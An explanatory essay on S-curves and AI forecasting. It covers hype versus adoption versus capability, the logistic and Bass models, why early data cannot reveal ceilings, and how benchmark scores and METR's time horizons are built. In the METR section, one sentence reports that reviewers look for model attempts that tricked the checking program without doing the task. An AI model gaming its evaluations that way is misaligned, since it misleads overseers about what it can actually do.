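# Telling AI hype from real progress early: what S-curves can and cannot show

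## Hype, adoption and capability, and the S-shaped curve

An S-curve, or logistic curve, describes a quantity that at first grows exponentially, then slows and levels off near a ceiling. Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in each equal period, such as doubling every year. Biologists have long used the curve for populations, and social scientists use it for the spread of new technologies, such as hybrid corn among American farmers. It comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because several measures of AI have climbed steeply for years, as an S-curve does early on. It is hard to tell during the climb whether it will stop soon or go much further.

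Some people expect AI to advance much further. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out their view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several economic growth forecasts in line with this view, including 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner.

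A common reply to forecasts of rapid AI progress is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, describes the usual exchange, in which one person shows a graph of AI capabilities heading for a level marked "High" and another redraws the line to bend over just below that level. The post calls this annoying but concedes that the slogan is technically true. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, makes a scholarly version of the argument, claiming that AI's growth has already stopped accelerating.

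AI enthusiasts and sceptics can use the same analogy to support their views. Duke University's *The AI Bottle* (2026) takes it from the physicist Albert Bartlett, who imagined bacteria doubling every minute in a bottle that will be full at twelve o'clock. At five minutes to twelve, the bottle is still 97 percent empty. If AI is at 11:55, an enthusiast can point to the five doublings still to come, and a sceptic can point to the limit set by the bottle's size. But Bartlett knew that limit because his example was hypothetical. Nobody knows where the limit is for AI, or even whether "AI" is a single thing with a single limit.

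### Three things that can rise separately

"AI is growing exponentially" can mean at least three things. Hype is attention and expectations that run ahead of what anyone has shown. Adoption is how many people or firms use a technology, and how much they use it. Capability is what a system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The three often rise together, but a graph of one doesn't reliably show how the others are changing. In the history of video calling, each of them at some point moved separately from the other two.

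AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had a working video telephone by the late 1950s and showed it to the public at the New York World's Fair in 1964. In 1970 it introduced an improved Picturephone for offices and homes. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 sets. In 1973 AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationwide. It had by then spent an estimated 500 million dollars on research and development, according to *Our love affair with the videophone*. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* calls the result the Bell System's first major market failure. The Picturephone had plenty of hype but almost no adoption. The technology worked imperfectly, sending a black-and-white picture about five inches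 square, slightly out of sync with the sound.

Over the next three decades the capability improved enormously, but adoption barely grew. AT&T tried again with a colour VideoPhone in 1992, which flopped, and a wireless version failed after its launch in 2000. Some years later, people routinely sent both voices and images over the internet, but Invention & Technology still described services that combined the two as a niche product at best. The magazine's explanation was that most people do not want to see, or be seen by, the person they are talking to.

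That explanation now looks weak. Daily participants in Zoom video meetings rose from 10 million in December 2019 to more than 300 million in April 2020, according to figures that Engadget's *Zoom usage peaked at 300 million daily participants in April* (2020) took from the company's earnings report. Sherman's BBC article, *Zoom sees sales boom amid pandemic*, reported the same thirtyfold rise and attributed it to millions of people suddenly having to work, study and socialise from home. Zoom's software could do roughly the same things in April as in December, so adoption had grown far more than capability.

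A critic who looked at those 33 sets in 1971 and concluded that video calling had no near future would have been right about adoption for decades, but wrong to conclude that the technology was stuck. Anyone who read the Zoom figures as a breakthrough in video technology would have mistaken a rise in adoption for a rise in capability.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist long sceptical of AI forecasts, thinks this sort of confusion is behind many bad predictions. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes another twenty years or more to reach mass use, and that a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale deployment before it reshapes an economy. Hype spreads much faster. Brooks notes that "AI agents" went from nothing in mid-2025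 to the sides of San Francisco's buses about a year later. His case for separating these timescales is more convincing than his estimates of their length. The twenty years for software rests on a few cases, chiefly the operating system Linux, and Zoom shows how fast use can grow when people already have the computers and connections they need and a pressing reason to use the software.

The economists Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that capabilities are already exploding, but they regard economic growth above 10 percent a year as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Their position shows that one can accept a capability chart and still reject the economic forecast attached to it. Naam (2026) disputes the charts themselves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark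 scores, and forecasts built on them, far overstate the length of task that AI completes in real work.

Hype, adoption and capability follow different curves over time. Hype can collapse, and the consultancy Gartner draws it as a peak followed by a trough in its "hype cycle". Capability seldom declines. The S-curve began as a model of population growth, and it fits adoption best of the three because a product can spread from person to person until no one is left to adopt it.

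### The logistic curve

Take a product that spreads by word of mouth, and suppose for the moment that there is no limit to the number of people who might want it. If each user brings in new users at a steady rate r, then N users bring in rN new ones per unit of time. In symbols,

dN/dt = rN

where dN/dt stands for the speed at which N is changing at time t. This equation gives exponential growth.

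Now suppose that only K people could ever use the product. As it spreads, users keep running into people who have it already. If they meet people at random, only a fraction 1 − N/K of those they meet can still become new users. Multiplying by that fraction gives the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of users so far, r is the growth rate at the start, when almost nobody has the product, and K is the maximum number of users. The term N raises growth because more users pass the product on, while the bracket slows it because fewer people are left to reach.

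A neat way to solve the equation is to follow the ratio of users to people who are not yet users, N/(K − N). Differentiating this ratio gives K/(K − N)² times dN/dt. Put the logistic equation in place of dN/dt and nearly everything cancels, leaving r times the ratio itself. The ratio therefore grows exponentially at the rate r and never slows down. Solving for N gives the S-curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt)), with A = (K − N₀)/N₀

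where N₀ is the number of users at the start and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. As t grows, the term with e shrinks towards zero and N approaches K.

The inflection point is when absolute growth, the number of new users per year, stops rising and starts to fall. This growth equals (r/K) × N × (K − N). The last two factors add up to K, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Growth is therefore fastest at N = K/2, half the ceiling, where it reaches rK/4.

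The proportional growth rate, by contrast, falls from the first day. Dividing the logistic equation by N gives this rate as r(1 − N/K), which barely changes at first. When 1 percent of the eventual users have joined, it is still 99 percent of r, so the start of the curve is nearly exponential. The table compares a product that begins with 1,000 users and has a ceiling of one million with one that doubles every year without limit. Both have the same r.

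| Year | Users, doubling without limit | Users, logistic with a ceiling of 1,000,000 | Logistic growth rate as a share of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 7,944 | 99% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 31,038 | 97% |
| 8 | 256,000 | 203,984 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 506,179 | 49% |
| 13 | 8,192,000 | 891,307 | 11% |

Estimating a ceiling from early data is difficult because after five years the two products' user counts differ by 3 percent, which is less than the error in many real counts. The gap grows to 20 percent by year eight, and by year 13 one product has more than nine times as many users as the other.

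### From Belgian populations to colour televisions

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the equation in 1838, after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Malthus had described unchecked growth, and Verhulst added the bracket to represent how competition for food and living space slows it.

The use of S-curves for technology owes a great deal to studies of hybrid corn. In 1943 the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published a study of how Iowa farmers had taken up hybrid seed. Adoption took more than ten years, and most farmers at first planted the new seed on only part of their land. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each region. Each region had its own starting date, slope and ceiling, and he explained much of the difference between regions by how profitable the seed was there. The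 rural sociologist Everett Rogers drew on more than 500 studies for his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, which sorted people by how early they adopt, from a few "innovators" to the last "laggards". If readiness to adopt follows a bell curve, with most people near the middle, then the running total of adopters follows an S-curve.

Frank Bass, who worked on marketing, turned these ideas into an equation for sales forecasts in 1969. He saw that the plain logistic curve cannot start by itself. With no users there is nobody to copy, and N stays at zero for ever. So he gave people two reasons to adopt:

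dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted so far, and 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt. The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as advertising or news reports, which affects people regardless of how many others have adopted. The coefficient q measures imitation, and Bass multiplied it by F because people can only copy those who already have the product.

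Suppose a market has one million eventual buyers, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, which are about average for the products that marketing researchers have studied. In the first year there is nobody to imitate, so only outside influence brings in buyers, 3 percent of the million, or 30,000 people. In the second year, each of the remaining 970,000 has a 3 percent chance of adopting through outside influence and a further 1.14 percent chance (0.38 × 0.03) through imitation, which makes about 40,200 new buyers. Imitation overtakes outside influence in the fourth year. New purchases peak in the eighth year at about 110,000, when imitation accounts for six out of every seven. They then fall because fewer than half of the eventual buyers are left, even though the product is just as good and its owners are just as persuasive.

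If p is zero, Bass's equation is the logistic equation with r = q. If q is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, so a technology can fill its market without following an S-curve.

The two coefficients also partly explain the history of video calling. A telephone with a screen is useless unless other people have one, and a 2004 paper by Steven Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs, summarised in *Our love affair with the videophone*, lists the lack of a critical mass among the reasons the Picturephone failed. With 33 sets in a city, there were almost no users for others to imitate. Zoom's growth looks more like the result of an enormous, sudden increase in p. The pandemic caused that increase, so nobody could have predicted it from the earlier curve.

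### When the curve is the right one

In the logistic equation, the N in rN represents the assumption that existing cases produce new ones, through contact or copying, and the bracket represents the assumption that cases fill up something of fixed size. An epidemic clearly fits both assumptions, and Astral Codex Ten uses it as the classic example. Infected people infect others until almost everyone has had the disease. A forecaster who knows how many people are at risk and how fast the disease spreads has reason to predict an S-curve before one appears in the data.

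The forecaster Theodore Modis, who estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, sets stricter conditions. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) requires a well-defined "species" that can multiply, a niche of finite capacity, and competition for a limited resource. He uses "species" loosely. He counts the Soviet Union as one because it came into existence at a definite moment, occupied a definite niche and changed little internally. He considers the United States a poor example because it took 150 years to take shape and new cultures kept arriving. An S-curve should therefore describe the Soviet Union better.

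Modis also allows forecasters to infer a logistic process when the data already fit a large section of an S-curve. This is reasonable for a process that is mostly over. Early in a process, there is no large section to fit, so forecasters have to rely on knowing the species and the niche.

Modis's conditions may make a failed forecast too easy to excuse. He regards logistic growth as a natural law, and holds that a forecast covers only the kinds of event that occurred during the period of the data. When a forecast fails, he can say that something unprecedented happened or that the species changed. In 2007, for example, he suggested that Microsoft's niche could well be half full, unless the company changed so much that it effectively became a different species. Microsoft's yearly revenue has since more than tripled, even after inflation. That could mean that the forecast failed, or that cloud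 computing turned Microsoft into a new species. If the second explanation is always available after a forecast misses, the curve gives little guidance about the future.

With those cautions, the number of people who use AI is a reasonable candidate for an S-curve, because people copy their colleagues and friends and the population is finite. But the number of users doesn't limit how much each person uses AI. Modis stresses that the forecaster must decide what to count before fitting a curve, and that this choice can change the forecast dramatically.

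### Does performance follow an S-curve too?

The slogan about sigmoids is usually applied to capability, and the S-curve for capability has a separate origin. In a 1986 book, Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, argued that a technology's performance also follows an S-curve when plotted against the effort firms have put into research and development. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) explains his reasoning. Early on, engineers are mostly exploring. They run experiments and find dead ends, and measured performance barely improves. Once they understand the technology, they exploit what they have learned, and performance rises sharply. Then, as they approach physical limits or the limits of the design, further effort improves performance less and less.

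Foster offered evidence from fields as different as artificial hearts, polymer chemicals and tyre cords. At least one of his forecasts also came true. He predicted that competitive advantage would move from chip makers to software makers, based on the rate of improvement per unit of effort in memory chips.

None of this follows from the theory of adoption, although the two curves look alike and people often cite them together. In the adoption model, growth slows because the people who have not yet adopted run out. Performance does not spread from one battery to another as adoption spreads between people, and nothing in a battery's design corresponds to 1 − N/K, the fraction of people who have yet to adopt. If performance flattens, it must be for some other reason, and anyone who predicts the flattening should explain that reason.

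The logistic equation might also describe capability if discoveries lead to further discoveries, as users bring in users, and if each technology contains a fixed stock of possible improvements that engineers gradually use up. K would then be the size of that stock. But nobody can count the stock the way one can count the farmers in Iowa, because it includes improvements that nobody has thought of yet. A new design may also add to it. Astral Codex Ten gives the air speed record as an example. In its tentative account, the record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and gave way to a better one. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and governments and firms had too little reason to pay for a successor. The record did eventually level off, but it had kept rising after earlier generations of engine reached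 their limits.

The curve's shape also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose that every doubling of research effort adds ten points to a machine's performance. Plotted against effort, performance flattens, since going from 100 units of effort to 200 adds no more than going from one unit to two. If firms double their effort every year, however, performance plotted against time is a straight line. If they then hold effort steady, the line soon flattens, and an observer might conclude that the technology had reached its ceiling when only effort had stopped growing. Foster's claim is about performance plotted against effort, but most charts in the AI debate plot it against time.

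Gans and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which they call the paradox of the technology S-curve. Managers plan around the curve as if it were a fact about the technology, but its shape results from managers' decisions, first to explore and later to exploit. The paper's main example is two electric car firms that used the same lithium-ion batteries. Better Place took the batteries as they were and built stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after investors had put in more than a billion dollars. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and kept working on the batteries, whose cost fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2018. On this view, a technology has a range of possible S-curves, and firms' choices determine which one occurs. Two companies are weak evidence, and *Choosing Technology* also describes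 the race to make human insulin, in which the firm that explored less won. Still, the cases make it hard to believe that every technology has one ceiling that an outsider could predict from its early performance. The historical record also gives Foster's claim uneven support, since performance has often improved in jumps.

Duke University names energy and the stock of high-quality public text written by humans as two possible limits on AI. By some estimates, AI developers could exhaust that text between 2026 and 2032. Showing that these limits on an AI system's inputs also limit its performance requires a further argument about how much performance each unit of text or energy yields and what developers could use instead.

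### The sceptical argument

With the terms in place, the reply to the steep curve can be set out as an argument.

1. Growth in AI must end, because nothing grows exponentially for ever.
2. Early data do not show where the growth will end.
3. Therefore the early growth of AI is no evidence that AI will become highly capable.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, but it is very weak. It specifies neither a date nor a level for the ceiling, so it holds whether the ceiling is just ahead or far above human ability. The second premise is a statistical claim, and the table above makes it plausible, at least for a curve that really is logistic.

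The conclusion that the growth tells us nothing does not follow just from the fact that exponentials end. Data that cannot settle where a curve will level off can still make some ceilings more likely than others, which makes them evidence, though perhaps not very strong evidence. The argument also applies the S-curve to capability, although the curve is best justified for adoption, which slows as potential adopters run out. Nobody has identified an equivalent population for capability. The conclusion could still be true, but the step from "we cannot see the ceiling" to "the growth tells us nothing" needs testing.

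## Why early growth does not reveal where it will stop

A ceiling slows a logistic curve from the very start, so even the earliest data hold some trace of it. The size of that trace follows from the ratio N/(K − N), which grows exponentially at the rate r. Multiply the ratio by K and call the result E:

E = KN/(K − N) = N/(1 − N/K)

E is a pure exponential. While N is small beside K the two are almost equal, so E is also the path that N would have followed with no ceiling. Turning the equation round gives

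N = E(1 − N/K)

The logistic curve therefore falls short of the matching exponential by the fraction N/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling the shortfall is 1 percent, and at a fifth of the ceiling it is 20 percent. (If both curves have to start from exactly the same value, the shortfall is very slightly smaller.)

The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every period.

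| Period | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |
| 14 | 943 | 6,210 | 16,384 |

By period 14 the largest value is 17 times the smallest, but at period 6 someone trying to work out which column matches their data has to tell 60 from 64. To tell a ceiling of 10,000 from no ceiling at that point, they would need measurements accurate to about half a percent.

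Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point only from about period 10 to just after period 13, because each doubling of the ceiling delays it by one doubling time. A forecaster who is wrong about the timing of the inflection point by two doubling times is therefore wrong about the ceiling by a factor of four.

### What noise can hide

Suppose each measurement may be off by about 10 percent in either direction. The shortfall at any single point is smaller than that error until the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling. In the table, this happens just before period 7 if the ceiling is 1,000, and just after period 10 if it is 10,000.

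Historical data can change by much more than ten percent when it is revised. When Modis, a forecaster who has fitted thousands of logistic curves, updated his curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, some of the old figures differed by up to 80 percent from the ones he had used.

More measurements help, because independent errors partly cancel out. But the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate r from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate can produce nearly the same data as an approaching ceiling. In the column with a ceiling of 1,000, the curve has reached a fifth of its ceiling by period 8 and is 20 percent behind pure doubling. An exponential with no ceiling, which starts at 1.04 and grows by 95 percent a period instead of 100, stays within 7 percent of all nine points from period 0 to period 8. If the data had errors of 10 percent, nobody could reject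 that exponential. By period 14 it would reach about 12,000, while the true curve would be at 943.

Mathematical biologists have reached the same result by more formal methods. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that the ceiling of a logistic model, the level at which growth stops, is "non-identifiable" from early data, meaning that very different values fit about equally well. Only the growth rate can be estimated. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle parts of a curve constrained the ceiling only to an extremely wide range, but gave tighter estimates of the growth rate and starting value than an equal number of points spread over the whole curve.

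### How far off the ceiling can be

Modis and his colleague Alain Debecker used simulation to measure how far a fitted ceiling is likely to be from the real one. They generated points from logistic curves with known ceilings, added random noise, and fitted a new logistic curve to the noisy points. They varied the amount of noise and the portion of the curve that the points covered, and published tables of the expected error for each combination. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 fits, though Modis later gave the number as 40,000.

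Their rule of thumb is that data covering half the curve, with an error of about 10 percent on each point, give the ceiling to within 20 percent. In 2007 Modis gave this rule a confidence level of 95 percent, meaning that the true ceiling should fall within that range 19 times out of 20, while the 1994 summary gave 90 percent. Modis complained that forecasters often leave out the confidence level. When they do, the margin of error usually has a level of only 68 percent, so the true value falls outside it about one time in three.

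An error of 20 percent is small, but forecasts become that accurate only late in the curve. By the halfway point, a logistic curve's growth rate has already dropped to half its initial value, so the slowdown is visible without a forecast. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, concede that a prediction becomes more accurate but less interesting as the data cover more of the curve. When their simulated data covered only the first fifth of a curve, a fitted growth rate 10 percent lower could go with a ceiling up to twice as high.

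The rule is also harder to apply than it sounds. It assumes that the process is logistic, as the simulated ones were. Modis also states it for data that cover half of the *fitted* curve, so a forecaster needs a fairly good estimate of the ceiling before using the rule to judge how uncertain that estimate is. If the fit puts the ceiling far too low, the data will seem to cover more of the curve than they do, and the forecaster will underestimate the error.

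### Why fits lean low

Modis warns that fitted S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. He writes that whatever program the forecaster uses, the curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse.

A likely reason is that noise below the true curve affects the fit differently from noise above it. If the latest points happen to fall a little below the curve, they exaggerate the bend and the fitted ceiling is too low. Points a little above the curve can cancel the bend altogether, so that the data look exponential, the fit has no definite ceiling, and the forecaster has no S-curve to publish. The fits that do have a ceiling will therefore tend to put it too low, even when the measurements are unbiased.

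Modis's remedy is to run several fits with different weights on the data points and keep the one with the highest reasonable ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent data heavily. He has to judge what is reasonable, and the published error tables no longer strictly apply once a forecaster picks among several fits. The remedy was also not always enough. Ten years after he forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, his figure proved 18 percent too low. When two critics pointed this out, he replied that 18 percent was within the expected error, which is a fair defence of the tables but doesn't make the forecast more useful.

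A COVID-19 forecast missed by much more. Early in the pandemic, *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* used a Richards curve, a logistic curve with an extra parameter that lets it be lopsided. The study predicted a final total of about 1.76 million American cases, with the curve nearly flat by mid-October 2020. By then the country had recorded nearly eight million cases, and it later recorded more than 100 million. The study did caution that predictions from early data are often futile and misleading. Later waves account for most of the gap, and a curve fitted to the first wave could not have included them, which makes such a curve unreliable for predicting where growth will end.

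### S-curves that are not logistic

Up to this point the difficulty has come mostly from noise, and better data could in principle remove it. A logistic curve has only three unknowns: its growth rate, its ceiling and its starting value. Three perfect measurements would determine it completely. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong, in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, found the usual explanations unsatisfying for this reason. In his view the deeper difficulty is that real S-shaped curves need not be logistic. They can follow the more general equation

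dN/dt = rN(1 − f(N))

where f(N) is a damping term, close to zero when N is small and rising to 1 at the ceiling. The logistic curve is the special case in which f(N) = N/K.

In an epidemic, that special case assumes that everyone has the same number of friends, drawn at random from the whole population, and meets them all equally often. In reality, friends tend to know one another, some people meet far more people than most do, and people change their behaviour during an outbreak. Each of these changes the shape of f.

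A common generalisation, which appears in *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (2021), sets f(N) = (N/K)^θ, where the exponent θ controls how early the damping takes hold. When a quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by 10 percent if θ is 1, which is the logistic case, but by only 1 percent if θ is 2, and by 32 percent if θ is one half. If an analyst measures this fall exactly but wrongly assumes that the curve is logistic, the estimated ceiling can be far off. When θ is 2, the analyst will conclude that the quantity is at 1 percent of its ceiling and overestimate the ceiling tenfold. When θ is one half, the estimate will be less than a third of the true value.

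A full series of perfect measurements would expose that mistake, because the growth rate would not fall as the assumed curve predicts. It would not help with Armstrong's most extreme example, in which the damping is exactly zero at first and switches on later, so the early data are identical to those of an exponential that never ends. Even perfect data up to some level of N show the damping only up to that level.

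Armstrong thinks the spread of technology may work this way. Early figures come only from innovators and early adopters. If those people take up new things differently from the majority, their numbers carry no information about how many of the majority will follow.

His argument applies to every extrapolation, including exponential ones, so it does not support the expectation that growth will continue. It also allows the use of knowledge from outside the data. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are, and an estimate of how many others each patient infects gives a rough idea of when it will run short of new hosts. When the ceiling is known, Armstrong would extend the pure exponential up to it and then make an informed guess at how much later the real turning point will come.

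Outside knowledge could have helped in forecasting the Zika outbreak in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, estimates of the outbreak's final size settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But a modeller could have known in January, without any case counts, that the turning point would probably have to come before May 2016, because mosquitoes spread Zika and become scarce in Brazil from May each year.

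### When the curve has already started to bend

Forecasters have trouble recognising a turning point even as they pass it. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* re-examined the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which came in two waves, and found that a fitted curve could have detected each change of direction only 5 to 10 days after it happened. For the second wave, a curve fitted to data up to the day after the turning point gave a final count of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate had jumped to 271, and it eventually settled at about 249, just outside the first range.

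A growth curve may also bend without leveling off. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied Spain's first wave of COVID-19 with a model that added people in lockdown to the usual groups of susceptible, infected and recovered people. In the model, susceptible people enter lockdown at one rate and, because they have essential jobs or ignore the rules, leave it at another.

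In this model, lockdown makes the curve of infections bend, but the bend alone doesn't show that the epidemic is coming under control. If confinement is strict enough, each infected person eventually infects fewer than one other on average, and the number of active cases peaks and declines. If it is a little too lax, cases settle into slower exponential growth, which continues until too few people are left to infect.

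Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. It fit the past data well, but its forecasts ranged from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially, with only a 26 percent chance that the measures would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, which is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a 26 percent chance is not small and the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, the model's estimate of when active cases would drop below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

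They then repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data generated from the model itself. The forecasts still diverged, and adding more data points did not always narrow their range. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictability* (2020), stated in its abstract that no one can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still spreading.

That answer is a little too strong for the artificial data. An analyst who knew the numbers were exact could in principle recover the model's few parameters and compute the later values. But the fitting procedure allowed for noise, as it would have to with real data, and tiny differences in the parameters within that allowance led to opposite outcomes. Practical forecasting faces the same problem.

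Castro and colleagues also observe that logistic and related curves cannot represent growth that slows without stopping. Anyone who fits such a curve to a bend in the data has already assumed that growth will reach a ceiling. The fit can estimate the ceiling's height, but it can't provide evidence that a ceiling is nearby.

### What early data can rule out

Early growth is still informative. If a process is logistic, its growth rate is r(1 − N/K), so the fraction by which that rate has fallen since the beginning equals the fraction of the ceiling already reached. If a quantity will level off 25 percent above its present value, it has reached 80 percent of its ceiling, and its growth rate has already fallen by four fifths. Steady growth therefore rules out a ceiling just ahead. A forecaster who is confident that the growth rate has fallen by less than a fifth can conclude that the ceiling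 is more than five times the present level.

If the line in Astral Codex Ten's example has been rising at a constant growth rate, and the sceptic redraws the graph so that it flattens just above the last data point, the result is not a logistic curve. It could be one of Armstrong's curves, with damping that starts late, but then the sceptic needs a reason to expect that damping. The general tendency of growth to follow logistic curves does not provide one.

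A rising growth rate is even more informative, because a logistic curve's growth rate only ever falls. On a logarithmic scale, where the slope is the growth rate, the curve begins as a nearly straight line and can only bend downwards. If the growth rate of a real quantity rises and stays up for longer than noise could explain, no single logistic curve describes that quantity in those units, however high its ceiling.

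Besides the logistic curve, the same test rules out every curve of Armstrong's general form in which the damping only increases as N grows. It also rules out Bass's curve for the sales of a new product, because the number of adopters grows at its highest percentage rate at the very beginning.

However, a falling growth rate does not show that a curve is logistic, or even that it has a ceiling. A quantity that gains ten units every year forever also has a falling growth rate, because each ten is a smaller part of the total. A rising growth rate, meanwhile, rules out only one logistic curve on its own, not several added together. Growth in Toronto's SARS cases sped up again in late April 2003 because a second wave had begun on top of the first, and the second wave also ended.

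The result also depends on whether we measure N or its logarithm. The growth rate of N is the speed at which its logarithm rises. If the logarithm follows an S-curve, that rate increases until the logarithm is halfway to its ceiling, then falls. Suppose that the base-10 logarithm of N starts at 0.1, at first doubles every period, and has a ceiling of 6. Over the first two periods N is multiplied by 1.9, over the next two by 7.9, and over the two after that by about 70. An observer who stopped there would have seen only acceleration and would be right to say that N is not following a logistic curve. But over the next three pairs of periods N is multiplied by 57, then 6.3, then 1.7, and it levels off at a million.

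A change of baseline can have a similar effect. A company might count the users of its new product together with those of an old one, which has a steady thousand. The number of new users may follow a logistic curve, but the growth rate of the combined count will rise at first, as new users make up more of the total.

Modis ran into the problem of units with Microsoft, because a forecaster can fit an S-curve to either the company's quarterly revenue or its cumulative revenue. If quarterly revenue has a ceiling, Microsoft settles at a steady size and its cumulative revenue keeps growing, but if cumulative revenue has a ceiling, quarterly revenue must eventually fall towards zero. Modis would choose between them by asking whether Microsoft is a passing phenomenon, like a single product, or is here to stay, like the internet, which a forecaster can't tell from the revenue figures.

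AI capability has no obvious unit, unlike infections or the sales of one product, which can usually be counted. Growth across the same AI systems can therefore speed up on one scale and slow down on another.

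## What measures of AI capability put on the vertical axis

Researchers measure AI capability mainly by benchmark scores, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and indexes that combine many benchmarks.

### Why benchmark scores flatten

The simplest unit is the percentage of benchmark questions a model answers correctly. It can't exceed 100, so a rising score has to flatten eventually, whatever happens to the model's underlying ability. For example, if a model's ability rose by one unit a year forever, and its score followed a logistic curve that reached 50 percent at an ability of 3, the score would eventually flatten even though ability kept rising at the same rate.

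| Year | Ability | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 98.2% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% |

An S-curve would fit the last column perfectly, with a ceiling of 100 percent. That ceiling comes from the test, since ability in this example has no ceiling. The late scores also give little information about how ability is changing. If ability had stopped growing in year 5, the score in year 6 would have been 98.2 percent instead of 99.8.

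Mistakes in a real benchmark can hold scores below 100 percent, and guessing alone earns about 25 percent on questions with four options. Very low scores also hide differences between models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

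Benchmark scores that flatten near the maximum are no evidence of a limit to AI ability. Scores that stayed at 60 percent for years on a test known to be sound would be much better evidence.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures models by the time a task takes a skilled person, a unit with no built-in maximum. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. In January 2026, METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number expected to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

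METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to finish the task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

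AI models then attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each. The checking program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for cases where a model tricked the program without doing the task.

For each model, METR now has a success rate on every task and a human time to go with it. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the fall by logistic regression. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a research note simplifies to

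p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The fitting procedure picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. To stop a large group of similar tasks from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number in its group, so four variations on one task count as much as two unrelated tasks.

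When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model has an 82 percent chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30 percent chance on a 48-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 10 minutes. These numbers are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026.

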